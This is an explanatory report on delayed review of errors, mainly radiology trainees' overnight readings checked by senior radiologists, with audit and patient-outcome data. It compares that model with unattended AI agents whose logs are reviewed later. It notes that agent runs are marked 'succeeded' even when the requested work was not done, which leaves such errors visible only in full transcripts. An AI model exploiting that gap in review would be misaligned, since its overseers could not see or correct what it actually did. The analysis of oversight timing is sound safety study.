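# How much harm occurs before a delayed human review catches AI errors

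## How delayed review works in hospitals and in AI systems

In a delayed review, a person checks an action after it has taken effect. Teaching hospitals have run their radiology this way for decades. A trainee reads scans overnight, other doctors treat patients based on that reading, and a senior radiologist rereads the scans in the morning. Some companies now use delayed review for AI agents, which are systems that carry out steps themselves, such as sending messages or changing files, instead of only giving advice. The agents work unattended, and a person reads the log the next day. In both settings, an error can do harm for hours before anyone corrects it. Radiologists were counting such errors long before there were AI agents to supervise, so this section begins with hospitals.

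A resident, a doctor still in specialist training, usually reads a night scan first and issues a preliminary report. A senior radiologist (an attending in North America, a consultant in Britain) later signs the final report, which replaces it. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* allows a preliminary report "for the purpose of directing immediate patient management" and warns that it will very likely be incomplete. Preliminary reports are therefore intended to guide treatment before a senior radiologist has checked the reading. The same guidance tells departments to label the preliminary report as preliminary and to archive it, because someone may have based a clinical decision on it. Any difference between the two reports is a discrepancy. A major discrepancy is one that could change treatment or outcome, though studies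 define that threshold differently.

### One scan, from 2 a.m. to the recall

*Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* (Friedman, Merman and Chopra, 2013) describes the typical bad case, in which a patient with a headache goes home after a normal first reading, and the final reading shows a bleed inside the skull.

At 2 a.m. a resident reads the man's head CT as normal. This first reading takes minutes, and the resident fits it in among many others. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) reports 993 CT and MRI scans over 21 nights in Nottingham, about 47 a night, while the residents also advised on which scans to do and handled urgent calls. At 2.40 the emergency doctor, relying on the resident's reading, diagnoses a harmless headache and discharges the man. This is the treatment decision, and the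 first point at which the error affects his care.

If a resident misses a bleed on a scan at 3 a.m., the attending may not catch it until 8 a.m., because most of the wait before the second reading is the wait for the day shift. *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2022) examined discrepancies at a large Seoul hospital that led to a recall, meaning that a patient who had gone home was contacted because the final report differed. It found a median of about nine hours between the two reports. Friedman and colleagues found a median delay of 4.8 hours, a mean of 8.6 hours and a maximum of 48.4 hours in 28 cases from two Toronto emergency departments.

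The attending then has to tell someone who can act, and the doctor who saw the man at 2 a.m. has probably gone off shift. In Seoul, the attending calls a liaison physician on a single phone line, then files the case in a reporting system that automatically texts the on-call doctors. Toronto required a telephone call for critical findings and a call or electronic message for the rest. Friedman and colleagues noticed that in several of their cases of late notification, staff had not properly followed the hospital's policies on prompt reading and direct communication.

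When a patient is still in the hospital, a message to the ward is nearly enough. But 19 of the 28 Toronto patients had already left by the time the emergency doctor was notified, and they had to be found. The doctors reached all 28 by telephone, though this group was easy to reach because 27 had been living at home and every chart had an emergency contact. The Toronto advice, which takes little effort to follow, is to check the phone number before discharge and tell night patients that a call may come within the next 24 to 36 hours.

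After the phone call, the man still has to take it seriously, travel back and get the care he should have had in the night. Some of the recalled patients in Seoul declined to return to the emergency department and went to an outpatient clinic instead. Patients with neurological disease were the most likely to return, and 81 of 102 did.

The review delay runs from the action until the correction reaches someone who can act on it. For a patient at home, it arguably ends when he answers the phone, because doctors can't treat him in his absence. The intervals from Toronto and Seoul end earlier, at the revised reading, so they probably understate the delay.

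### Why hospitals accept the wait

Hospitals can avoid delayed review by keeping an attending radiologist in the department all night, and many do. Bruno, Duncan and colleagues (2018) reviewed both models in *Overnight resident versus 24-hour attending radiologist coverage in academic medical centers* and leaned toward resident coverage. They argue that residents' overnight error rates are low enough that an attending may not make the reports meaningfully more accurate, while attending coverage costs much more and may weaken training. Son and colleagues also describe night work as indispensable to residents' training, and mention reluctance among both trainees and attendings to give up the existing system.

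Bruno and colleagues also argue that delayed review can provide a better check. Under the traditional model, every night scan gets two readings, and the second often comes from a subspecialist, such as a brain radiologist for a head scan. Most hospitals that bring in night attendings have them work alongside the residents, as in the daytime, and generally lose both the universal second reading and the subspecialist. Bruno and colleagues even suggest that 24-hour attending cover could make patients less safe, but they present this as a possibility, and it needs evidence from patients to be convincing.

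Hospitals may not have enough staff to put a consultant on every night shift anyway. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the United Kingdom's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or about 2,300 full-time posts. UK hospitals spent £362 million in 2025 on outsourcing, insourcing and temporary doctors to keep up with scan reporting.

The amount of review a trainee gets depends on experience. Guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists suggests that a fifth-year trainee may issue reports that need little review, while a trainee who has not yet passed the college's fellowship examination should have every report read twice. In Nottingham, consultants reviewed nearly all the scans the next morning, but Dean and colleagues had to exclude from their study 21 scans that senior trainees had reported alone and no consultant had reviewed.

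In one of two common variants, the night reader works away from the hospital. American companies began selling remote night readings around the turn of the century, and radiologists nicknamed them "nighthawks". According to Hunter and Krupinski (2014), in *University-Based Teleradiology in the United States*, the remote reader sometimes issues the final report and sometimes only a preliminary one, which a radiologist at the patient's own hospital finalises later. The University of Arizona has run such a service since 1997. Its senior residents give most of the after-hours readings and an attending follows up, although some client hospitals don't accept residents' reports. Communication can also be difficult because the remote reader and the treating doctor work for different organisations. In the British census, 89% of the heads of radiology departments reported difficulties in communication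 between the remote companies and the doctors who had requested the scans.

In the other variant, no radiologist of any rank reads at night. Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty (2019), in *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department*, describe a West Virginia hospital where, for 8 to 12 hours a night, emergency doctors read plain X-rays themselves and treat patients based on what they see. A radiologist reads the films in the morning. The emergency doctor on the day shift then logs any discrepancy and decides how serious it is, and nurses make the phone calls. The doctor judging the urgency may therefore never have met the patient. The two most dangerous misses in three years were both collapsed lungs. One patient had gone home, so the hospital had to reach the patient by phone to call them back. The other was already on a ward, where the team promptly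 involved a surgeon. Neither patient came to obvious further harm.

### Immediate, delayed and anticipatory oversight

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts human oversight of AI systems by timing. In synchronous oversight, or immediate review, a person watches the system work and can step in before an output takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, or delayed review, a person periodically reviews the system's operations, for instance through daily logs or weekly audits. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits on the system's actions before it runs and revises them based on how it behaves.

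The first two differ in whether a person can intervene before an individual output takes effect, regardless of how many hours pass. If a system produces decisions all night but releases none of them until a person has reviewed the batch in the morning, Baum and Laux count that as slow synchronous oversight.

Two overnight jobs for the same AI agent show the difference between immediate and delayed review. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) describes a feature that runs a programming agent unattended on a schedule. In one of its sample instructions, the agent starts at 2 a.m., tries to fix the top bug on a team's list and opens a draft pull request, which is a proposed change to the program. The change has no effect until a person accepts it, so this is immediate review, however long the draft waits. Another job, described in Anthropic's documentation, runs every weeknight.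 The agent reads new bug reports, labels them, assigns each to a member of staff and posts a summary in the team's chat for the start of the day. The labels and messages take effect at once, so a developer who checks the log at nine in the morning is doing delayed review.

Suppose that one night the second agent takes a serious fault for a trivial one. The steps line up with the patient's fairly well:

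| Step | The man with the headache | The mislabelled fault |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | A resident reads the scan as normal | The agent judges the fault trivial |
| Action | An emergency doctor sends him home | The agent labels it, assigns it and posts the summary |
| Second look | An attending opens the scan at 8 a.m. | A developer reads the log, perhaps the same morning |
| Message | A call to the emergency department | A note to the person now responsible |
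| Contact | A call to the patient | A search for anyone who relied on the label |
| Correction | Return and treatment | A new label, plus repair of whatever followed from the old one |

The two cases differ in the second row. After the resident reads the scan, another doctor who has examined the man can question a normal result before he is discharged, whereas the agent decides and acts in a single step. The American College of Radiology also wants preliminary reports to be labelled as preliminary, but anything the agent posts through a user's linked accounts appears under that user's own name.

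Both jobs also have anticipatory oversight. The user chooses which code repositories the agent can access, which internet addresses it can reach and which outside services it can use. Anthropic includes all of the user's connected services by default, with permission to write to them, so the user has to remove the ones the job doesn't need. During the run, a second AI model normally allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for approval, though in some cases the agent still stops until a person answers. Hospitals also set limits beforehand, such as Seoul's rule that only senior residents report alone at night.

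For Baum and Laux, delayed oversight corrects how the system behaves in future and comes too late for the decision already made. Radiology doesn't fully fit this description, because an attending who recalls a patient is trying to correct that decision, or at least help the person it affected. Some delayed review of AI, however, can change only the system's future behaviour. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The logs carried no names, so a tutor who spotted a wrong explanation had no direct way to tell the student who had received it. The course used the tutors' comments to update the assistant only once, and the tutors came to doubt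 whether their corrections mattered. Faas and colleagues expect delayed review of large volumes of AI output to become increasingly common.

### Four quantities behind the harm

The harm done before review depends on how often the first decision is wrong, how often the reviewer notices (the detection rate), how long the correction takes (the review delay) and how fast the damage becomes permanent. The last factor determines the recovery window, the time after an error during which a correction still prevents the harm. With numbers for all four, one could calculate how long a review can safely wait.

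In the case of the man with the headache, there would have been nothing to correct if the resident had seen the blood. If the attending had missed it too, nobody would have called the man, and the hospital's records would show a scan on which two readers agreed. Because the attending did see it, the harm depends on the delay before the review and the window in which treatment can still help. A six-hour delay may do him very little harm if the bleed is small and stable, but could kill him if it is growing. A hospital can shorten the delay by changing its rota, but the window depends on the injury.

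Some errors in an agent's log can also wait longer for review than others. A wrong label on a minor fault can probably wait, but once the wrong customer has opened a confidential file, review is too late to prevent the disclosure. Some errors are also easy to miss. According to Anthropic's documentation, a run counts as "succeeded" when the session ends without a reported failure, whether or not the agent did what the user asked. Blocked requests and unfinished work appear only in the full transcript, so a reviewer who checks only the list of runs will catch almost none of these errors.

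Friedman and colleagues observed that the literature mostly counts misreadings and that relatively few studies look at what happened to the patients. Son and colleagues said much the same nine years later. This is partly because the first and second readers' reports are already on the hospital's computer and are easy to compare. Published discrepancy rates run from under 1% of scans to about 30%. These rates are only a proxy for the true error rate, because a discrepancy is counted only if the second reader notices something, and the second reader can be the one who is wrong. Dean and colleagues therefore call their discrepancies "consultant-perceived".

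The recovery window is the hardest to measure and has the least data. Measuring it requires following the patients and also judging what an earlier correction would have changed, which nobody can observe directly. The Toronto study provides a rough estimate. From the charts, one emergency physician judged that 19 of the 28 cases involved a change in treatment that a 24-hour delay in diagnosis would not have adversely affected. Because 24 hours was the only cut-off, the study does not show how much sooner the correction had to come in the other nine.

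## Audits of how often the final report differs from the first

Of the four quantities that determine the harm, hospitals have the most data on the first, how often the first decision is wrong. To estimate it in an audit, a researcher compares every preliminary report from a run of nights with the final report on the same scan and grades any difference by how much it could have mattered to the patient. The discrepancy rate is the share of reviewed scans with a difference. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' audit template, a trainee compares perhaps 50 or 100 consecutive preliminary reports with the final ones and goes through the possible discrepancies with a consultant.

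### Three weeks of nights in Nottingham

The Nottingham evaluation by Dean and colleagues is a good example of the method because it gives full definitions and counts. It covered 993 CT and MRI scans from the nights of 13 June to 3 July 2022 at a major trauma centre with more than 1,300 beds. Eleven residents wrote the preliminary reports, and 48 consultants reviewed them as part of their ordinary work. A fourth-year trainee who was not one of the eleven then sorted the differences into three grades. A minor discrepancy was worth noting but would not have altered the patient's immediate care. A significant discrepancy could have influenced that care but was unlikely to cause lasting harm. A major discrepancy was a missed critical finding that would have changed the treatment and might have affected the long-term outcome.

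| Grade | Scans | Share of 993 | Average per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 88 | 8.9% | 4.2 |
| Significant | 38 | 3.8% | 1.8 |
| Major | 18 | 1.8% | 0.9 |
| Any discrepancy | 144 | 14.5% | 6.9 |

The significant and major grades together cover 56 scans, or 5.6%. Doctors might have treated these patients, two or three a night, differently overnight if a consultant had read their scans first.

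In 45 of the 56, the resident had not mentioned the finding, and in the other 11 the resident had mentioned it but misjudged what it was or how much it mattered. Yang, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents*, found a similar split at a Korean hospital, where 23 of 30 important discrepancies were failures to see something. A consultant who only checked the resident's statements would probably catch few of these errors, so the consultant has to read the scan again. Dean and colleagues had no separate category for overcalls, so little can be learned from their figures about patients who were treated overnight for something they didn't have.

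The Nottingham audit found only 18 major discrepancies in three weeks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1% to 2.8%. The smaller audits in the Royal College's template are even less precise. At Nottingham's rate, an audit of 50 reports would find no major discrepancies about 40% of the time, and an audit of 100 would find none about 16% of the time. The template's suggested local target for major discrepancies is 5%. Nottingham easily meets it if "major" means only the 18 worst cases, but narrowly misses it if "major" means every discrepancy that could have altered treatment.

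### The large audits

*Radiology Resident Interpretations of On-call Imaging Studies* (Cooper, Goodhartz and colleagues, 2008) covered far more examinations, 141,381 from January 2000 to March 2007. The attending who reviewed each resident's reading also graded it, from 0 for no discrepancy to 3 for the most serious. Attendings gave 95.7% of the examinations a 0 and 3.3% a 1, which counted as minor. Grades 2 and 3, which counted as major, made up 1.0%, and grade 3 alone made up 0.13%.

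About two thirds of those examinations were plain X-rays, on which the two readers had major disagreements only 0.65% of the time. The rate was 1.4% for CT of the head and nervous system, 2.5% for CT of the body, and 1.8% for all CT together. Nottingham's rate was also 1.8%, but the match may well be a coincidence, since the two studies graded disagreements differently and Nottingham also included MRI.

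Wu, McInnes and colleagues (2014), in *CT in adults*, pooled 58 studies with 388,123 CT examinations. The combined rate was 7.7% for all discrepancies and 2.4% for major ones (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 3.2%). Rates varied widely between studies, and differences in body region and training explained only part of the variation, so the 2.4% is an average over studies that were measuring somewhat different things. Szymanski, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *On-Call Radiology Resident Preliminary Report Major Discrepancies*, conducted a meta-analysis of major discrepancies in on-call residents' reports only.

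Much of what an audit counts is probably ordinary disagreement between two competent readers rather than a result of letting trainees work alone, since senior radiologists also disagree with each other. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, the major discrepancy rate was 2.9% when the first reader was a staff radiologist and 2.2% when it was a resident, a difference well within chance. Cooper and colleagues compared their residents with results from RADPEER, an American programme in which radiologists score one another's earlier readings. The rate of serious disagreement on CT was 1.8% for the residents and 1.7% for the RADPEER radiologists. A British study of emergency abdominal CT, which the Royal College's template cites, found a larger difference, with major discrepancy rates of 4.6% for trainees and 3.1% for consultants. Even in that study, having a consultant as first reader would have removed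 only about a third of the major discrepancies.

### Why published rates run from about 0.2% to 30%

A study of 203 body CT scans by Tieng and colleagues is near the top of the range, and Cooper and colleagues list it with a major discrepancy rate of 10% and a minor rate of 20%. Some large American databases have rates well under 1%. The studies still differ widely when minor discrepancies are left out, because the major rates for residents alone run from 0.3% to 10%, according to Practical Reviews' *Most After-Hours Resident CT Report Discrepancies Are Minor*. Residents at one hospital are very unlikely to be thirty times as accurate as residents at another, so most of the spread must come from differences in how the studies count discrepancies.

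The rate depends most obviously on what counts as a discrepancy. Cooper and colleagues also list a study by Ruchman and colleagues of 11,908 examinations, which found minor discrepancies in 21.4% and major ones in 2.6%, so the rate is 24% or 2.6% depending on whether minor ones count. *RADAR* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems that review radiology reports, cites a rate of about 2.6% for discrepancies in emergency imaging that required notifying the physician directly. *Impact of resident call eligibility on major discrepancy rate* counted a changed report as a major discrepancy only if a delay in communicating the finding could have worsened the patient's outcome. By that standard, first-year residents had 59 major discrepancies in 3,331 CT and other cross-sectional studies, or 1.8%. This last definition is probably the most useful for judging delayed review, because it excludes errors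 that could have waited until morning.

The discrepancy rate also depends on who reviews the reports. *Attending Radiologist Variability and Its Effect on Radiology Resident Discrepancy Rates* examined five years of call readings and found that attendings differed widely in how readily they recorded a discrepancy. The researchers repeatedly simulated an "average resident" to see how much the rate would vary for reasons unrelated to skill. On chest CT, the simulated resident's discrepancy rate averaged about 3%, with a 95th percentile of 5.8%. The department's existing threshold for concern was 4%, so an average resident could exceed it through chance and strict reviewers.

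A reviewer may also grade differently after seeing the first answer. Wu and colleagues found a major discrepancy rate of 2.0% across 43 studies in which the second reader could see the first report, and 12.1% across five studies in which the second reader could not. The second figure comes from only five studies and has a confidence interval of 4.4% to 29.4%, so the sixfold gap may partly reflect other differences between the studies. Still, it suggests that reviewers who start from the resident's report overlook some of its errors, which lowers the audit's rate.

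The discrepancy rate across all scans can be low even when the rate among patients with dangerous conditions is much higher, because most of the scans show nothing dangerous. Yang and colleagues studied 1,132 patients whose doctors had phoned the on-call resident with a question about an abdominal examination. They found important discrepancies in 30 patients, or 2.6%. Among the 359 patients who had one of the dangerous conditions on the researchers' list, such as active bleeding or a ruptured organ, the rate was 8.4%. For bowel obstruction, the residents got 10 of 52 cases wrong, or 19%.

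Finally, an audit can include only the discrepancies that were recorded. *Discordance rates between preliminary and final radiology reports* describes an audit that relied on paper forms, but only 82% of the 2,830 scans had one in the archive. The researchers sampled 104 of the scans with no paper form and found an electronic copy for 71. The discrepancy rate in those 71 was 4.2%, compared with 2.0% in the main group. The sample had only three discrepancies, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

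A log kept by busy attendings can lose much more than that. In *Emergency imaging discrepancy rates at a level 1 trauma center* (2013), the data came from seven years of such a log. According to AuntMinnie's *Experience matters*, an article on a radiology news site, the attendings noted significant misses or discrepancies for internal quality control. Here is that log next to the Nottingham evaluation:

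| | Trauma centre log | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | Discrepancies the attending thought significant and noted | Any difference the consultant identified |
| Scans | 53% X-rays, 42% CT, 4% ultrasound | CT and MRI only |
| Period | Seven years | Three weeks |
| Result | 648 of 193,722 (0.33%) | 144 of 993 (14.5%) |

Nottingham's rate is more than forty times as high. The X-rays explain only some of the gap, because even if all 648 discrepancies had been on CT scans, the trauma centre's CT rate would be only 0.8%. Nottingham's rate without minor differences, which is the fairest comparison, is 5.6%, still seven times as high. The Nottingham residents may have made more errors, but it is more likely that most of the gap arose because attendings at the trauma centre corrected many reports without logging them.

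Three audits that counted every change between the preliminary and final reports, then identified the clinically significant ones, found similar rates. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* analyzed 1,250 CT scans and found that the final report differed from the preliminary one in 14% of cases, and in a clinically significant way in 6%. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* found rates of 16.9% and 6% across 7,209 CT reports, with almost no difference between scans read in the hospital and scans read remotely. The Nottingham audit found 14.5% and 5.6%. A reasonable estimate for night CT is that the second reader changes about one report in seven, and makes a change that could affect treatment in about one in seventeen. The larger audits found rates of 1% to 3%, mostly because they used a stricter definition of "major" or relied on attendings to log each case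 themselves.

### What raises the rate

The type of scan has a large and consistent effect on the rate of major discrepancies. *Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call environment* gives rates of 3.7% for MRI, 2.4% for CT, 1.4% for X-rays and 0.6% for ultrasound. In *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents*, Ruutiainen, Durand and colleagues (2013) found that the odds of a major discrepancy were more than five times as high for CT and ultrasound combined as for X-rays. CT probably accounts for most of that difference, since ultrasound had the lowest rate in the other study. A CT scan has many more images than an X-ray, and so more places where a reader can miss a finding.

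Discrepancy rates also vary by body region, though less consistently. Wu and colleagues' pooled rates of major discrepancies were 0.8% for the head and 0.7% for the spine, against 2.8% for the chest and 2.6% for the abdomen. In Nottingham, the consultants disagreed with 21.6% of the readings of the chest, abdomen and pelvis and 11.7% of the brain readings. But half of the night's scans were brain scans, so these produced 8 of the 18 major discrepancies, more than any other group. If a hospital's early-morning reviewers checked only the scans with the highest error rate, most of those eight patients would be left waiting for review.

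Ruutiainen and colleagues analysed 8,062 overnight reports from 12-hour shifts and found 79 major discrepancies, meaning changes that could affect the patient's management or outcome. The head of the residency programme checked each one to keep the attendings' standards consistent. The rate was about 1% for the first ten hours and 2% for the last two. After adjustment for scan type and other factors, the odds of a major discrepancy were still 1.94 times as high at the end of the shift. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was tiredness or the body clock, because the last hours of a night shift always come around dawn.

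Dean and colleagues found no significant effect of the hour, but their test was unlikely to detect one because it compared 13 separate hours and counted every discrepancy, most of them minor. Ruutiainen and colleagues looked only at major ones. In Nottingham, there were 2 major discrepancies in the 73 scans from 7 to 9 a.m. (2.7%) and 16 in the 920 scans before that (1.7%). Two cases are too few to prove anything, but the difference is in the same direction as Ruutiainen and colleagues' result. AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* mentions a larger study that also supports that result, in which errors peaked after the tenth hour of work across 2.9 million examinations. It also reports higher odds of error among neuroradiologists on busier shifts (1.27 times) and at weekends (1.69 times). Ruutiainen and colleagues found no effect of either on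 their residents, so the evidence is stronger for a risk at the end of a long shift.

Comparing night with day takes a very large sample because the difference is small. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) used 5,883,980 readings from an American remote-reading company between 2012 and 2016. Fully trained specialists issued the preliminary reports, and radiologists at the client hospitals wrote the final ones. For advanced scans (mainly MRI and CT of the blood vessels), the major discrepancy rate was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. For common scans, it was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. The paper also gives a risk ratio of 0.57 for day against night on the common scans, but those two rates imply a ratio of about 0.93, so the rates seem more reliable. On this evidence, reading at night adds about 8 major discrepancies per 10,000 advanced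 scans and about 1 per 10,000 common ones.

The absolute rates in that dataset are almost certainly too low. The trade news site DOTmed explains that radiologists at the client hospitals reported differences voluntarily, and that the company's own committee then graded them. If a hospital radiologist corrected a report without reporting the difference, it was not counted. The comparison between night and day could still be valid if hospitals were equally likely to report night and day errors, which is plausible but hard to check. Other data are less clear about which hours are worst. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* describes a study of children's radiologists by Sammer and colleagues, in which the rate of cases with something to learn from was highest between 5 and 10 p.m. rather than later at night.

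Trainees' discrepancy rates do not consistently fall with experience. In Cooper and colleagues' database, the share of readings with no discrepancy rose only from 95.4% for first-year residents to 96.1% for fourth-years, and the major discrepancy rate stayed at about 1% throughout. In *On-call radiology resident discrepancies*, Mellnick, Raptis and colleagues (2016) found that rates across 153,420 examinations rose from 1.31% for the most junior group to 1.88% for the most senior. In Nottingham, second-year trainees had 4 major discrepancies in 346 scans and fifth-years had 8 in 430. Dean and colleagues suggest that senior trainees may take on harder scans and give a definite answer where a junior would defer. If so, the raw rates understate how much the seniors have improved. But hospitals review senior trainees' work less, and these rates do not show that their scans can go without review.

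### Why a discrepancy rate is not a harm rate

An audit measures disagreement between the first and final reports. The person grading a discrepancy usually judges the harm it could have caused, often without knowing how the treating doctor acted on the first report. The emergency doctor may have distrusted a normal reading and kept the patient in, or the right treatment may have been under way for another reason. In the audit that used triplicate forms, 14 of the 37 discrepancies graded as significant needed no change in the patient's care.

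Unlike most auditors, Dean and colleagues went back two years later to the follow-up scans and clinical notes of the patients with discrepancies. They found no documented harm, even among the 18 major cases. They think prompt consultant review may explain this, but acknowledge that their design cannot establish it. The result is reassuring, since harm was most likely to appear in those 18 patients. But the notes may not record a night of avoidable pain or an extra day in hospital as harm from a misread scan. The follow-up also left out the 849 scans on which the consultant agreed with the resident, so it could not identify patients whose problem both of them had missed.

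The numbers are also too small to rule out a serious problem. At Nottingham's rate, a hospital would have about 310 major discrepancies a year. If one in twenty led to lasting harm, about 15 patients a year would be affected, but an audit with 18 major discrepancies would have about a 40% chance of finding no lasting harm.

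## Studies that followed the patients

Son and colleagues followed almost five times as many patients at their hospital in Seoul as Dean and colleagues did in Nottingham. Between January 2013 and January 2021, the Seoul emergency department recalled 759 adults after a CT or MRI scan. The hospital lost track of 73 of them. For the other 686, the researchers searched the medical records for admissions and three adverse outcomes: a delayed operation, a stay in intensive care, or death in hospital within 30 days.

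| Stage | Patients | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting population | 171,419 | 10,000 |
| Recalled | 759 | 44.3 |
| Followed | 686 | 40.0 |
| Admitted to hospital | 147 | 8.6 |
| Adverse outcome | 41 | 2.4 |

Of the 41 adverse outcomes, 40 were delayed operations and one was a stay in intensive care. Nobody died in hospital within 30 days. Son and colleagues describe the 171,419 as emergency patients, but their department sees more than 150,000 cases a year, so the number presumably includes only patients who had a CT or MRI scan.

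The rate of adverse outcomes stays low when the 73 patients lost to follow-up are included. It rises from 2.4 to about 2.6 per 10,000 if they fared like the others, and to 6.7 if all of them had an adverse outcome.

A more serious problem is that the study counted only patients who had already left. Patients who were still in the emergency department at 8 a.m., or already on a ward, could not be recalled, so they were not counted, however much the misreading had affected their care. The study also left out all children and any errors that the attending missed too.

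The rate of 2.4 per 10,000 is also an average over day and night. Residents also wrote preliminary reports during the day, when an attending was in the building, and 10 of the 41 adverse outcomes came from those hours. The other 31 came from the hours when attendings were away, which made up roughly half the week. If no more than half of the scans were done in those hours, the rate without an attending present was at least 3.6 per 10,000.

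Most of these outcomes are poor measures of how the patient's health changed. If a woman with missed appendicitis goes home at 3 a.m. and has surgery the next afternoon, her operation was delayed whether or not her appendix burst in the meantime. Admission is an even weaker sign of harm, because many of the 147 would have been admitted immediately if the resident had read the scan correctly.

### Whether a longer wait did more harm in Seoul

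Son and colleagues divided the recalls by whether the final report came more than nine hours after the preliminary one. The hospital admitted 98 of the 401 patients with late reports (24.4%) and 49 of the 285 with earlier ones (17.2%). After adjustment for the type of scan, the disease and whether the finding was critical, the odds of admission were 1.65 times as high in the late group (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.47). The paper gives the p-value for the unadjusted difference as below 0.001 in one place and 0.02 in another. The counts are consistent with 0.02, so the evidence is moderate.

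If the late patients had been admitted at the early group's rate, 69 of them would have gone into hospital instead of 98. The researchers think some illnesses got worse during the wait. They give the example of diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall. Doctors can often treat mild cases without admission, but the bowel can perforate if treatment comes late.

That is plausible, but the two groups probably differed in other ways. On a weekday, a scan at 10.30 p.m. waited more than nine hours for the attendings to return at 8 a.m., while a scan at 5 a.m. could have a final report within three or four hours. People who come to an emergency department late in the evening may have different illnesses from those who come before dawn. Patients scanned while no attending was on duty were also more likely to need admission (24.2% against 17.1%), and the final model did not adjust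 for this. Some of the apparent effect of delay may therefore be due to the hour of the scan. To separate the two effects, a hospital would have to shorten the wait deliberately.

The odds ratio for adverse outcomes with late reports was 1.00, but this isn't good evidence that the delay did no harm. It rests on only 41 events, about 24 in the late group and 17 in the early one. The confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 1.91, so a long wait could have nearly halved the odds of an adverse outcome or nearly doubled them.

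The outcome measure was also poorly suited to detecting an effect of delay. Almost every event was a delayed operation, and a patient who went home needing surgery could count as one whether the wait was four hours or twenty. Longer waits could therefore lead to many more burst appendixes while barely changing the number of delayed operations. A better study would record the patient's condition at surgery.

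### Why abdominal errors were the most dangerous

Digestive disease accounted for 150 of the 686 recalls but 17 of the 41 adverse outcomes. It was the only significant predictor of an adverse outcome, with odds about six times those of the miscellaneous comparison group (interval 1.76 to 21.28).

| Final diagnosis | Patients followed | Admitted | Adverse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digestive disease | 150 | 39.3% | 11.3% |
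| Urinary or genital disease | 36 | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Neurological disease | 102 | 15.7% | 3.9% |
| Tumour | 180 | 13.9% | 5.0% |

Appendicitis, obstruction and perforation often need surgery and can get much worse within a day. The neurological recalls were mainly for small bleeds after a head injury, which according to Son and colleagues seldom deteriorate quickly or need aggressive treatment. Among patients well enough to go home, a missed appendicitis was therefore probably a more urgent reason for recall than a missed brain bleed. Patients with large bleeds are presumably too ill to be sent home.

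The admission rate also differed by type of mistake. In about three quarters of the Seoul cases, the resident had failed to see the finding, and 17.7% of these patients needed admission. In the rest, the resident saw something but misinterpreted it, and 32.9% needed admission. Son and colleagues suggest that overlooked findings tend to be subtle, so the disease tends to be mild, while disease that is easy to see but misread can be well advanced. A wrong diagnosis can also lead to the wrong treatment, as when a resident mistakes appendicitis for diverticulitis.

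A smaller American study supports the same conclusion. Gergenti and Olympia (2019), in *Etiology and disposition associated with radiology discrepancies on emergency department patients*, studied patients discharged from Penn State's emergency department in Hershey, Pennsylvania. Residents read 81,201 examinations on evenings, nights, weekends and holidays over about a year, and the hospital's call-back list recorded 174 discrepancies. Staff told 17 patients to return urgently, and 16 did.

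Five of the 16 needed surgery, all for abdominal or urinary problems. One was a 13-year-old girl with a perforated appendix, whose MRI the resident had read as normal. Another was a 36-year-old man who had gone home with a diagnosis of diverticulitis but also had an abscess and a perforated bowel. Of the other three, one had a stone blocking the tube from the kidney, one had a partial bowel obstruction, and one had a bowel that was either obstructed or had stopped moving. Outside the abdomen, the most worrying case was probably a 35-year-old woman who needed blood thinners for clots in her lung. The resident had read her chest CT as normal.

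Gergenti and Olympia report no deaths or significant lasting illness among the patients who returned, but these were fewer than a tenth of the patients with discrepancies. They did not examine what happened to the other 157, whom staff had told to see a specialist or their own doctor without urgency. A physician assistant or nurse practitioner made that decision and did not have to check it with an emergency doctor. Five operations in 81,201 examinations is 0.6 per 10,000, but that total includes X-rays and ultrasound, so the rate isn't directly comparable with Seoul's.

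### What the Toronto doctors thought the errors had done

Friedman and colleagues relied on doctors' judgements instead of a recall list. They asked 40 emergency doctors in Toronto to record, over six months in 2011, every misreading that had made them call a patient back or change treatment, or that worried them for another reason. The radiologists did not know about the study, so they had no reason to read more carefully than usual. The doctors recorded 28 cases from 18,185 images, most of which were X-rays, and 23 of those cases came from the 4,888 CT images. The CT rate of 0.47% is close to Seoul's recall rate of 0.44%, though a third of the Toronto patients had not yet left.

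A researcher then interviewed the doctor who had logged each case. The doctors thought the first reading had caused extra pain in 5 of the 28 patients, extra illness in 3 and a longer hospital stay in 7. They did not think it had caused any deaths or changed anyone's long-term outcome. An emergency physician on the research team reviewed the charts and judged that the corrected reading had a major effect on care in 16 cases, including 6 in which it affected surgery.

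The interviews captured pain and extra days in hospital, which rarely appear in the larger studies and which a search of admissions would miss. But the doctors judged cases they had handled themselves, without long-term follow-up, and the researchers did not check the doctors' impressions against the hospital's inpatient records. They also did not check the log against the radiology system to count the misreadings the doctors had failed to write down.

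### Patients who were still in the hospital

In *The Clinical Impact of Resident-attending Discrepancies in On-call Radiology Reporting*, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis reviewed 1,482 discrepancies from a 17-month period and found a change in the patient's care in 661 of them (44.6%). The most common change was another scan, and 50 patients had a procedure such as surgery.

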